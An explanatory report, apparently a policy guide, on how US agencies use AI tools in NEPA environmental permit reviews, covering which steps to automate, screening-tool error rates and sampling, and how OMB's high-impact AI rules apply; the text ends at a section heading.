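# Using AI to review federal infrastructure permits, and keeping the decisions sound

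## How a federal permit review works and where AI has entered it

In a federal permit review, a United States agency decides whether a power line, pipeline, mine, bridge or similar project may go ahead, and on what conditions. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) governs much of this review. For more than fifty years, it has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. NEPA is a procedural law, so once an agency has studied what a project would do to the land, water, wildlife and people around it, the agency may approve the project even if it would cause harm. Since 2023, agencies have been building and testing artificial intelligence (AI) tools for parts of this work, such as searching past reviews, drafting new ones, sorting public comments and handling applications.

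NEPA applies only to projects that use federal land, receive federal funding or loans, need a federal permit or license, or are led by the federal government, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026). A privately funded solar farm on private land that needs only state and local approvals does not require NEPA review. Most solar farms fit this description. About 95% of installed solar capacity is on private land, according to Zapatka and Landau (2026) in *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force.

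### One power line, from application to decision

A hypothetical company wants to run a high-voltage line across eighty miles of federal land, most of it managed by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), an agency of the Interior Department. The line would cross a river, a corner of national forest and the habitat of a protected bird.

The company applies to BLM for a right-of-way, which is permission to build on and use a strip of public land, and supplies a route, engineering plans and field surveys. Applicants usually hire an environmental consultant for the surveys, and the consultant often writes much of the review document under the agency's direction. As the lead agency, BLM runs the review and is responsible for its content.

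Work on a federal permit can start well before the official review clock does. Alex Herrgott, who led the federal Permitting Council in President Trump's first term, said agencies used to demand months of studies before accepting an application as complete (Soraghan, 2026, *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*). Herrgott calls this a "starting block loophole" because it hides the true length of the process, and says agencies have now dropped the practice. A later official start makes a review look shorter, which can distort comparisons of review times across administrations.

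Once BLM accepts the application, it chooses a level of review. A new line of this length would probably get the fullest one, an environmental impact statement (EIS). BLM starts the EIS by publishing a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Other agencies with a stake in the project join as cooperating agencies. For this line, they are the Forest Service, for its corner of the forest, and the Army Corps of Engineers, for the river crossing. This combination of agencies is typical. In the low-carbon energy EISs that Zapatka and Landau examined, Interior was the most common lead department and the Defense Department was its strongest partner, mainly because the Corps routinely cooperates on actions that affect waterways or wetlands.

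Specialists, whom agencies call subject-matter experts, then do the analysis. On this project they would include a biologist for the bird, an archaeologist for buried sites and an engineer for the tower foundations. They work with the consultant to describe the existing environment and compare the estimated effects of each alternative route and of building nothing. Their draft EIS goes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which comments on whether the analysis is adequate. The lead agency answers the comments it has received, revises the analysis and issues a final EIS. *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes this sequence.

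The public traditionally comments at the draft stage. Landowners, tribes, environmental groups and rival companies write in, sometimes by the thousand, and the agency has to work out what each letter objects to. But BLM has stopped seeking comment on certain draft statements, ending a 46-year practice, according to Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*. NEPA's text does not specifically require public comment, as Soraghan notes, but two environmental groups sued in December 2025 over nine mining, oil and gas projects that Interior had reviewed without it. Ted Boling, a former career official at Interior and the White House, told Soraghan that comments also show an agency what it has missed while it can still fix the problem.

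At the end, a deciding official, in this case a BLM manager with authority over the right-of-way, signs a record of decision. It states the route and the measures the company must take to limit damage, and explains why they were chosen. The consultant may have written most of the pages and the biologist may have made the crucial judgment about the bird, but the signature makes the decision the agency's, and the agency must defend it if opponents sue.

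The details of a review vary more between agencies than they once did. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, used to issue regulations that guided every agency. CEQ rescinded them in February 2025 and made the repeal final on January 8, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and agencies now write their own procedures. More than 60 have revised theirs or are doing so, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). Congress has since changed the statute too. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) announced on December 3 that the president had signed a permitting law. The Senate's text of that law set a deadline for nearly every stage of a review.

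### Three levels of review, and the reviews beside them

Few NEPA reviews require an EIS. If the same company wanted only to replace some aging poles in an existing corridor, BLM could probably use a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that the agency's past record shows normally have no significant effect on the environment. Staff check that the project fits the class and that nothing unusual about the site rules it out, and the NEPA work ends there. Despite its name, an exclusion is a way of complying with NEPA and exempts the agency only from writing the longer documents, as the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) explained in a hearing memo.

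The environmental assessment (EA) falls between the two and is for projects whose effects are uncertain or probably not significant. A short new spur line might get one. If the agency finds no significant effect, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and makes its decision. Otherwise, it has to prepare an EIS.

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set deadlines and page limits for the longer documents. An agency has one year and 75 pages for an EA, and two years and 150 pages for an EIS, or 300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex. Agencies can extend the deadlines, and appendices do not count toward the page limits. Zapatka and Landau found that 83% of energy-related assessments finished since the act met the page limit. Among impact statements, 32% were under 150 pages, another 33% were under 300, and roughly a third exceeded even the higher limit.

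An agency can also split the analysis into two rounds. It first writes a programmatic review of, say, all likely power-line corridors in a region, and then a shorter "tiered" review for each line, which reuses the regional work. Only 161 of the 1,326 low-carbon assessments and statements in the same dataset were programmatic or tiered. Tiered statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones, but the samples are small and the comparison leaves out the time agencies spent on the regional reviews.

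Other laws apply alongside NEPA, whichever level of review the agency picks. For the invented line, BLM would consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about the bird under the Endangered Species Act, and state and tribal officials about historic sites under Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act. The company would need the Corps's approval under the Clean Water Act to place fill in the river or its wetlands. Each of these reviews has its own experts and legal test, and the Endangered Species Act, unlike NEPA, restricts what an agency may approve. The Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026) therefore counts them separately. The 27 reviews and authorizations it lists as completed in the last three months of 2025 include both historic-preservation consultations for broadband projects on the Navajo Nation and NEPA reviews for mines.

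The order of these reviews can matter as much as their length. Salmon live in both rivers and the sea, so two agencies often have to review a project's effects on them. Herrgott told Soraghan that running those two reviews at once had saved one project eight months. By the same logic, writing a NEPA draft faster does not speed up a project that is waiting for its wetlands permit.

### How many reviews there are and how long they take

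Zapatka and Landau provide the best recent count for energy. In a public collection of NEPA documents covering about 60,000 reviews, they identified 31,508 that concerned energy and found that 91% of those were categorical exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at BLM.

The Department of Energy and BLM account for 30,745 of the 31,508 reviews, or nearly 98%, because the collection has a substantially complete set of exclusions and assessments only for them. The 91% is therefore a solid finding about those two agencies but weak evidence about the Army Corps, the Forest Service or the commission that licenses gas pipelines. Many of the exclusions also cover office tasks or research grants and never lead to construction. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) puts exclusions and assessments together at about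 99% of all NEPA analyses across the government, but it relies on a 2011 tally of stimulus-funded projects and a report on transportation alone. Impact statements are still probably a small share of all reviews, so software for drafting them affects few reviews, although those include most of the largest projects.

Zapatka and Landau describe exclusions as taking days or weeks, but some take longer. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that wants a legal deadline for exclusions, looked at 133 exploration projects and found that 37.5% of those approved through an exclusion had waited more than 100 days.

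About a year is a reasonable working estimate for how long an assessment takes, though the figures vary. Zapatka and Landau give a median of 10 months across low-carbon projects in one place and 421 days, nearly 14 months, for standard assessments in another. The Council on Environmental Quality cites an average of 9.6 months at the Transportation Department, but only for assessments that the department both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, which excludes the slowest ones.

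Impact statements have the best data on review times, but their published figures also appear to conflict the most. For statements finished in 2024, the Council on Environmental Quality found a median of 2.2 years from notice of intent to final EIS, down from 3.6 years in 2019, with 41% done in two years or less. EPA, arguing for stricter limits in its own rules, says that an EIS takes four years on average. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few reviews last more than a decade and pull the mean far above the median. From 2021 to 2024, counting through to the record of decision, the median was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8. The 2.2-year median describes an ordinary review, but it leaves out the last step, signing the record of decision, which typically adds almost three months.

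These numbers mostly predate the current changes. The White House says that Interior's emergency procedures can now permit energy and mineral projects in under 28 days, and that agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025 under a policy of trying exclusions first. It is harder to say whether permitting as a whole has become faster. Boling told Soraghan in March 2026 that the government had not released enough solid data to tell, and called the area "very opaque".

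### Four AI terms

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to instructions. It builds its reply piece by piece, each time computing what could plausibly come next. This is enough to summarize a long impact statement or draft a competent paragraph on soil erosion. Unless the model is connected to a source of documents, it works only from its training and what the user types in.

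Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes that connection. A search program looks through a chosen collection, such as BLM's past statements on power lines, and gives the language model the best-matching passages along with the question. The model then answers from those passages and can cite the pages. If the search misses an important survey, the answer will omit it too, and readers won't be able to tell from the wording that anything is missing.

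A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run programs, inspect the results and revise its work over many steps. Software developers were the first to use these agents, but drafting a section of an EIS is similar in some ways, since it involves reading a folder of reports, extracting data and assembling a document from a template.

A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist or does not contain what the text attributes to it. Language models are prone to both faults because they can easily generate a plausible reference, with a likely author, a real journal and a sensible year. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes invented titles less common, but a draft can still cite a real wildlife report for a finding it does not contain, and a reviewer will catch that only by opening the report.

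### From PermitAI to the 2026 grants

The federal effort began with a filing problem. Over fifty years, agencies had produced hundreds of thousands of NEPA documents and too often put each one away after its project ended, according to the Department of Energy's *Faster, Better Permitting with PermitAI* (2025). In 2023 the department's Office of Policy started PermitAI with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the department's research laboratories. PNNL gathered the documents from scattered databases, converted them into a form software can read, and in June 2024 released a first collection of about 28,000 documents and 4.6 million pages. The second version has grown to roughly 140,000 documents, according to PNNL's *PermitAI* slides. The 91% figure is based on this second version.

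In 2024 the Permitting Council, which coordinates and funds efforts to speed up federal permitting, paid for 13 technology projects at 11 agencies. ExecutiveGov reported that the projects included improvements to an Interior tool for analyzing public comments. The Permitting Council (2024) also described work at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that funds broadband, to build environmental screening into grant applications. Two administrations that agree on little else about NEPA have both pushed for AI in permitting.

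In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump directed agencies to "make maximum use of technology" in environmental review and permitting, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI In NEPA Analysis And Permitting* (2025). CEQ followed with a Permitting Technology Action Plan, whose release Jamison (2025) reported in *White House Council on Environmental Quality Unveils Permitting Technology Action Plan* on June 2. CEQ has also issued a common data standard for agencies' permitting software. Agencies do not even use the same names for the chapters of a review. Zapatka and Landau found that BLM files a project's effect on the view under "Visual Resources", the Department of Energy under "Aesthetics" and the Forest Service under "Scenic Resources", so a search for one heading misses the others.

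In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan, a government-wide strategy, backed pilot tests of PermitAI across agencies. Four agencies had already joined the Department of Energy in the effort: Agriculture, Interior, the Army Corps and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Interior's secretary later issued an order that encourages AI in permitting and requires a "human-in-the-loop", a person who oversees the system's work. Beveridge & Diamond notes that these moves come after staff cuts, when agencies are under orders to work faster with fewer people. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that pressure alone will speed reviews and wants Congress to fund the staff to do them.

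The largest recent funding came on June 12, 2026, when the Permitting Council (2026) announced over $14 million for three projects: $7.1 million to the Army Corps, $4.8 million to the Coast Guard, which permits bridges, and $2.8 million to NTIA. Not all of this is AI in any strong sense. Emily Domenech, the council's executive director, told Bloomberg Government that some of what agencies want to automate is "not that complicated", such as replacing PDF forms with digital ones (*White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting*, 2026). In August the Permitting Council (2026) added $5.85 million for IPaC, Interior's online tool for checking a site for endangered species. IPaC does not yet include the marine species that a separate agency manages.

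CEQ also invited selected private vendors to demonstrate products to agencies on July 31, and the White House (2026) promised agencies a catalog of the tools by late 2026. In June, a senior data official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told reporters that AI was already shortening licensing reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026).

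The table below gives the main government tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says on its *PermitAI* web page that the PermitAI tools support expert review and do not replace it. Most are still in testing, and the laboratory is looking for commercial partners or further funding to develop them.

| Tool | Step it serves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA (PermitAI) | Finding past reviews and asking questions about them | In testing, with more than 700 users |
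| Exclusion screening (PermitAI) | Identifying categorical exclusions that might apply | In development and testing |
| WriteNEPA (PermitAI) | First drafts of EA and EIS sections | In testing with subject-matter experts |
| CommentNEPA (PermitAI) | Separating, summarizing and sorting public comments | Tested on more than ten real cases at four agencies |
| EngageNEPA (PermitAI) | Helping the public find meetings and comment periods | In testing with agency staff |
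| NTIA's EA tool | Choosing between an EA and an EIS; drafting routine EA text | Funded June 2026 |
| Army Corps workflow system | Moving applications and data through a review | Funded June 2026 |
| Coast Guard bridge permit system | Taking in applications and filing documents | Funded June 2026 |
| IPaC (Interior) | Checking a site for endangered species | In use; marine species to be added |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission tools | Reviewing license applications | In use, with further testing |

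## Deciding which steps to give to software

How much of a permit review an agency hands over to an AI tool matters more than how advanced the tool is. A simple online questionnaire that determines whether a project needs an environmental study can do more harm than a powerful language model that fills in forms.

The steps an agency could give to software range from moving data between forms, through finding documents, drafting text, and recommending a finding, to making the finding itself. A finding here means a conclusion with legal effect, such as that a project fits a categorical exclusion. The further along this range a step is, the harder mistakes are to spot and the less clear it is who should answer for them.

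### From copying to deciding

Suppose the power company from the previous section only wants to replace aging poles in its existing corridor on BLM land. Software that moves data would copy the route and the number of poles from the company's application into BLM's case system. It might put a figure in the wrong field, but anyone who compares the application with the case record can see the error. Accountability hardly changes, because the company is still responsible for what it submitted and BLM is still responsible for its own files.

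Software that finds documents would look for earlier reviews of the corridor and records of protected species nearby. Staff can check what the search returns, but they can find what it missed only by searching another way. Interior's site-checking tool, IPaC, is known to omit marine species. Until the Permitting Council's grant adds them, a user who takes an empty result to mean "no protected species" could overlook salmon in the river. The biologist is still responsible for the analysis but now depends on a search that somebody else designed.

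When a model drafts part of a review, such as the paragraph on soil erosion, it also chooses which facts to include and how strongly to word the finding. The specialist who approves the paragraph is then responsible for reasoning that he or she did not do. Agencies already face a similar problem because consultants write much of the text, but an agency can ask a consultant why a sentence is there and usually get a true answer.

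Software might recommend a finding, such as that the pole replacement fits a particular exclusion. An official still signs, but starts from the software's recommendation. An outsider can no longer tell from the signature alone whether the official weighed the facts or just clicked "approve", so accountability depends on whether the official had the time, information and authority to disagree.

If the software makes the finding, the application goes through and nobody reads it unless something goes wrong. The agency is still legally responsible, but no employee made the decision, so none can explain it firsthand. A badly written rule also causes errors in every file that meets its conditions, in every office that uses the tool, whereas a careless employee's errors are limited to his or her own caseload.

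### Where the three 2026 grants fit

The technology grants that the Permitting Council announced in June 2026 mostly pay for work near the bottom of the ladder.

The Army Corps of Engineers will use its $7.1 million to replace the five older systems that run its regulatory program with a single one, according to the Permitting Council. The new system would carry applications through each procedural step and take over routine data management, which the Corps believes could save more than 42,000 staff hours a year. Nearly all of this work is moving data. The council also says the old systems limit the use of "AI and digital labor", but it does not define that phrase, so anyone overseeing the project should ask for a list of the tasks it covers.

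The Coast Guard's $4.8 million continues a bridge-permit project that began with a $500,000 grant from the Permitting Council in 2024. Staff now copy and paste from applicants' forms, and Domenech, the council's director, told Bloomberg Government that this puts errors into permits. The new system will scan documents into the administrative record, the documents an agency relied on and a court examines if someone challenges the decision. It will also add the Coast Guard's map data to each project from the start.

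Domenech said the bridge system will also scan existing environmental and navigation documents to work out how different measures for limiting damage would affect related projects. Comparing those measures goes well beyond copying and is part of the analysis, so an engineer who uses the comparison needs to know which documents the system used.

Accounts differ on what the third grant, $2.8 million to NTIA, will fund. Bloomberg Government's report of the Domenech interview describes a tool for making "smarter decisions" about whether a project needs an EA or an EIS, and for drafting the parts of an EA that are "always the same". The council's own announcement mentions only the drafting. It says the "Tiered EA Agent Tool" will automate EAs for projects that cannot use an exclusion. A tool that helps choose the level of review recommends a finding, which gives software a larger role than writing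 EAs does. NTIA should decide which tool it is buying before it decides how to supervise it.

Domenech argues that AI is replacing "mundane tasks", such as copying from one spreadsheet to another, and not the official who authorizes a permit or much of the subject-matter expert's technical work. Domenech therefore does not fear more lawsuits claiming that AI made the decision. Staff can spend the time saved on complicated reviews or on checking what the AI produced.

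That is a fair description of the Corps project and most of the Coast Guard one, but not of NTIA's. The choice between an EA and an EIS depends on whether a project has reasonably foreseeable significant effects, a legal test that someone has to apply to the facts of a site. Even a tool that only drafts comes close to making the same judgment, because an EA is meant to establish whether the effects are significant, and a stock sentence saying that a cable will not significantly affect wildlife already states a conclusion on that question.

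### Screening projects for exclusions

NTIA's earlier screening tool is a better test of Domenech's argument because states already have to use it. NTIA built the Environmental Screening and Permitting Tracking Tool (ESAPTT) with $2.6 million from the council for BEAD, a large program of broadband grants to states. States act as joint lead agencies for the program's environmental reviews, and in *NEPA for BEAD FAQs* (2025), NTIA tells them to use the tool to identify exclusions and generate the draft and final documents.

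NTIA's *Environmental Screening and Permitting Tracking Tool (ESAPTT) Overview* (2026) sets out the steps. A specialist in the state broadband office uploads a project description and a map, then answers a questionnaire that brings up exclusions that might apply. The specialist selects one and confirms that the project qualifies. Another questionnaire covers extraordinary circumstances, which can rule out an exclusion for a project that would normally get one. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Looking to Speed Permitting for BEAD* gives nearby hazardous waste and effects on endangered species as examples. A state official then certifies a draft decision memo and sends it to NTIA, which reviews and approves it.

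Under the written rules, then, people make the finding. NTIA (2026) has also told states that qualified staff must prepare, supervise or substantially review every draft decision before submitting it. But at an industry conference, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, described an automated system in which companies answer questions and the tool itself can then grant the exclusion. Roth expected 95% of BEAD projects to qualify, as Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025) reported.

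Roth's account puts the tool at the top of the ladder, while NTIA's written procedure puts it at most one rung lower. The difference matters legally because guidance from NTIA (2025) defines applying an exclusion to a project as a decision in its own right, a "CE determination". Some of the questions behind that decision are close to clerical, such as whether a trench stays inside an existing right-of-way, but others require judgment. For example, a project with extraordinary circumstances can still get its exclusion if the company agrees to sufficient mitigation, and somebody has to judge what is sufficient. Domenech's argument therefore fails for this tool unless the state specialist and NTIA's reviewer make that judgment themselves.

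Other tools for the same job automate more or fewer steps. CE Works, which the White House began testing with BLM's field office in Moab, Utah, in January 2026, leaves staff to choose the categorical exclusion. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Demos Tech to Speed Up Federal Environmental Reviews* (2026) says the software lets an agency's experts work on the determination together, routes it for approval and generates a record to publish.

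The consulting firm ESA offers a chatbot that reads a project description and suggests exclusions. ESA's *CE Virtual Assistant* page notes that agencies can now adopt more than 2,000 exclusions from one another, far more than any one employee could know. But a list that long also makes it easier to find an exclusion that seems to fit a project that shouldn't have one. An agency that uses such a tool would do well to have it give the best argument against each exclusion it suggests.

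The criteria also change. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Permitting Tech Plays* describes how a court can uphold a project's exclusion but read the category more narrowly, so that every later project has to address something new. The agency's national office writes a briefing, consults its lawyers and holds a webinar. Field staff send back questions and may wait months for answers, by which time someone may have challenged the same category again. Software could make this much faster, because an agency can update one questionnaire faster than it can retrain hundreds of people. The center also proposes systems that automatically apply legal updates to all relevant analyses. Someone would still have to interpret each ruling, and a mistake would reach every office the same day. A screening tool therefore needs a named lawyer or NEPA specialist who is responsible for its rules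 and dates each change.

Agencies will have to make these choices soon. In May 2025, the White House included automated project screening among the minimum functions it asked agencies to provide, according to Construction Owners' *White House Launches Tech Reforms for Faster Permitting*. The permitting law that the president signed on December 3, 2026 now requires it. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA implementation*, lists it among the functions that agencies must have within 180 days of enactment, by the start of June 2027. The law also gives agencies one year to decide on a complete application that needs neither an EA nor an EIS, so a screening result can now determine the legal deadline as well as the level of review. Johansson adds that automated screening does not show that the applicant's information was accurate, and that staff need to be able to trace each result to the information behind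 it.

### Narrow steps or an agent that plans its own work

A screening tool can use a language model in two ways, and the choice affects how easily staff can trace a result. In the first, ordinary code controls the order of the work and calls the model for one small text task at a time. In the second, the model works as an agent and chooses its own next step, including which files to open and when to stop. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compare the two in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* and strongly prefer the first for any task with real consequences.

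For the pole replacement, a narrow-step program might take the coordinates from the application and check them against habitat maps without using a language model. It would then ask the model only whether the description mentions digging outside the existing corridor. The model could answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and would have to copy out the sentence it relied on. The code would send every "yes" and "unclear" to a person. An agent would instead get the whole folder and be told to work out the level of review. It might start with the maps, or it might find a ten-year-old review of the same corridor and treat that as enough.

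Raab and colleagues object to agents mainly because the agents' actions "may not be open to review or facile interpretation". Their own software records every instruction given to the model, every input and output, and which outputs were used to produce others. If a result is wrong, an auditor can trace it back to the step that failed. They built CommentNEPA, PermitAI's tool for public comments, this way.

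The narrow design also has weaknesses. Someone has to foresee every step. If nobody writes one for wetlands, the program will never check for them, whereas an agent reading the whole file might notice the word "marsh". Limiting the answers to a fixed list guarantees only their form, so the code will accept a wrong "no". Raab and colleagues' software also tries out new instructions for the model and favors the ones that experts rate well. That should improve results over time, but two identical applications could get different answers a few months apart, so the record has to show which version of the instructions the model used for each.

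Agents have become much more capable since Raab and colleagues wrote in September 2025, which weakens objections based on agents' mistakes. The objection about tracing remains stronger, because even an agent that logs everything it does can follow different steps for each file. An agency therefore cannot approve the procedure once and assume that the agent will follow it for later files.

The narrow-step design is better for exclusion screening because the same questions apply to every application, and applicants are entitled to have the agency ask them in the same way. AI agents make more sense for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as finding an old survey. An agency could also use one as a second reader that can flag a file but not clear it. The choice of design doesn't determine how much of the decision an agency hands over to software. A narrow-step program that clears applications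 with no person involved is still making the finding, and NTIA's questionnaires can do much the same job without a language model.

### What a screening tool misses: an illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 1,000 applications that might qualify for an exclusion, and 50 of them need fuller review. A screening tool catches 90% of those 50, so it flags 45 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95 applications. In total, it flags 140 applications and clears 860, including the 5 it missed.

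The tool flags 90% of the files it should flag (its recall), but only 45 of the 140 files it flags, or 32%, should have been flagged (its precision). Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the tool gets 900 of the 1,000 files right, while a tool that cleared every file without reading it would get 950 right.

The 5% share of applications needing fuller review matches Roth's expectation for BEAD. The share may be higher for energy projects, since 91% of the reviews that Zapatka and Landau counted were exclusions. If it were 9%, the same tool would miss 9 files per 1,000. Both percentages reflect how many projects the agencies reviewed more closely or expect to, which may differ from how many needed it.

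When the tool wrongly flags a file, a staff member has to read it, see that the project qualifies and send it on. The error takes so little time only if a flag leads to a closer look and not straight to an environmental assessment (EA), which takes around a year. If the tool led to 95 needless EAs, it would not be worth using.

Wrongly clearing a file usually does much more harm than sending one for study it doesn't need. The project skips the study that might have found the problem, and no one is due to look at it again. The damage may be done before anyone learns of the mistake. If opponents notice in time and sue, the company may lose its permit after it has started spending money on the project.

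The new law makes this kind of error harder to undo. It cuts the time to sue over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). It also restricts agencies from revoking or altering issued permits. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group critical of the bill, analyzed the Senate's amended text before it passed and concluded that the restriction protects even permits that an agency granted illegally. One exception covers harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate", but Earthjustice thinks the word "immediate" would exclude slower harms such as a higher risk of cancer. As Johansson notes, the same limits help developers plan around the terms of their permits. They also give agencies more reason to get the screening right the first time.

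The obvious safeguard is to have staff reread a random sample of the cleared files. A 10% sample is 86 files. Each of the five wrong files has a 90% chance of escaping it, so the chance that all five escape is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of finding even one. Larger samples do better, at a price:

| Share of cleared files reread | Files reread | Chance of finding at least one error | Average number of the 5 errors found |
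|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 41% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 215 | 76% | 1.25 |
| 45% | 387 | 95% | 2.25 |
| 100% | 860 | 100% | 5 |

To be 95% sure of finding at least one error, staff would have to reread about 45% of the cleared files. Including the 140 flagged ones, they would read 527 applications, more than half of the original pile, and on average would still miss more than half of the errors. To be 95% sure of finding all five errors, they would have to reread 99% of the cleared files.

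Making the tool more cautious may take less staff time. Suppose the agency adjusts it to catch 98% of the files that need fuller review, while wrongly flagging 30% of the rest. It would then flag 334 files and clear 666, only one of them wrongly. Staff would read far fewer files than with the 45% sample and miss fewer errors. Not every tool can reach both rates, so the agency should ask the vendor to demonstrate them on the agency's own files. Staff can also read every cleared file for projects in places where a mistake would do the most harm, such as near mapped habitat, and sample the others.

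A 10% random check is still worth doing as a slow way to measure the tool's accuracy. Over ten batches like this one, it would find five errors on average and would almost certainly find at least one, but by then the tool would have wrongly cleared about 50 projects. A single clean check is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, since even a tool that missed half of the 50 problem files would pass about 7% of the time.

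The agency should therefore measure recall before the tool clears anything, using old applications that experts have reread and agreed on. The original decisions can't serve as the answer key because some were probably wrong. The test also needs plenty of applications that required fuller review. If the tool catches 45 out of 50 of these, its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If it catches 270 out of 300, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%. Staff who screen applications by hand also miss some, so they should take the same test to show whether the tool misses more.

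## Meeting the federal rules before a tool is used

Before a tool handles a live application, the agency has to decide whether the tool counts as "high-impact" AI. If it does, the agency must test it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. The requirements for other AI are much lighter.

The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which numbered it M-25-21. The memo replaced a Biden-era one and covers all executive agencies, including independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses and must stop any that lack them.

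M-25-21 is still the governing memo in late 2026. OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement in July, and other agencies have kept applying it since. OMB has added one requirement for buying language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require contract terms on truthful and ideologically neutral output. Staff must also have a way to report output that violates these principles. The language-model memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

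A September 2026 executive order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, existing legal definitions stay the same for now, so the order does not change which tools the rules cover. Searches of agency documents may need to include both names.

### The test for high-impact AI

To meet the test, the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something OMB lists. The list covers civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, housing and other programs; access to critical government resources or services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets such as high-value property.

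The environment is not on the list, so if a tool led BLM to misjudge the harm to the protected bird on the power company's route, that harm alone would not satisfy the second part. The permit for the line probably would satisfy it, because a high-voltage line is critical infrastructure and can start fires.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use, such as diagnosing patients and screening job applicants, that it presumes are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision or action. Environmental review is not on the list. The closest entries cover the design and construction of public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed, and decisions on requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits". An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing. OMB does not expressly require written notice for other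 uses, so an agency could classify a permitting tool as low-risk and explain very little.

OMB does not define "principal basis", though its phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, by Interior's chief AI officer (McMaster, 2025), uses "a principal basis" in one place and "the principal basis" in another. The second wording would cover far fewer tools. A human signature doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact, because OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact decision process without being a principal basis for the decision.

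The most detailed official reading is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued after consulting OMB. OPM asks what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own work supplies the justification. If officials merely ratify what the AI produced, the output is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of the written procedure. OPM presents these as its own views, not OMB determinations, and they concern only hiring, so they apply to permitting only by analogy.

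The memo does not cover some tools, because OMB's definition of AI excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". If NTIA's screening questionnaires run only on fixed rules, none of the memo's safeguards apply to them, even if the tool grants exclusions that nobody reads. A sensible agency would still put such a tool through the same test.

### Applying the test to four permitting tools

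Document search is the easiest case. Suppose a tool finds old reviews of the corridor where the company wants to replace its poles, and a biologist reads them and writes the analysis. The search is not high-impact, because the conclusion is based on the old reviews and the biologist's reasoning. But if the search finds nothing and staff record that as a finding, the search becomes high-impact because it is the only basis for the finding. OPM makes a similar distinction in hiring, where an official must still make the required certification even if the AI raises no warning.

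Comment sorting usually falls outside the category too, provided that staff read the original letters and write the replies. If they read only the summaries, the tool determines which objections the agency considers. The agency could respond that comments are only one of many inputs to a decision on a power line, and that would often be the stronger argument. Translation is a harder case because OMB's presumed categories include translation for an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision or action". A tool that translates comments from Spanish may therefore need a written explanation even if the sorting does not.

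Whether using AI to draft an EIS is high-impact depends on how the agency reviews the draft. In OPM's view, an AI-drafted job description is not a principal basis for a decision if the responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts it. If the official adopts it "without substantive, documented review", the use is high-impact. By that reasoning, two BLM offices could use the same drafting tool and have to classify it differently. The use would be high-impact in an office where an engineer and a biologist receive a 300-page draft on Friday and approve it on Monday without documented review, but not in one where they check the model's comparison of routes against the field surveys and record their changes.

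An agency might also argue that no single section is a principal basis for a decision that rests on the whole EIS. That argument is convincing for a paragraph on soil erosion but much less so for the comparison of routes, which the deciding official relies on to choose one. OMB's rules also cover AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency, which arguably includes AI used by a consultant whom the applicant pays but the agency directs. The agency should therefore ask its consultants which tools they use, and for what.

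The case for treating a tool as high-impact is strongest when it screens applications for level of review, because an exclusion ends the NEPA work. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 140 applications for closer reading and cleared 860. Staff read the flagged files and can justify their decisions on them, but if nobody reads the cleared files, the tool's answer is the only justification for clearing them.

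The agency's best counterargument is that the second part of the test isn't met, because choosing a level of review is a procedural step that grants no permit and so has no significant effect on safety or infrastructure. That is plausible for the office tasks and research grants behind many exclusions, but weak for a power line or a mine, where skipping the study can mean that nobody finds a hazard before construction.

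### What high-impact status requires

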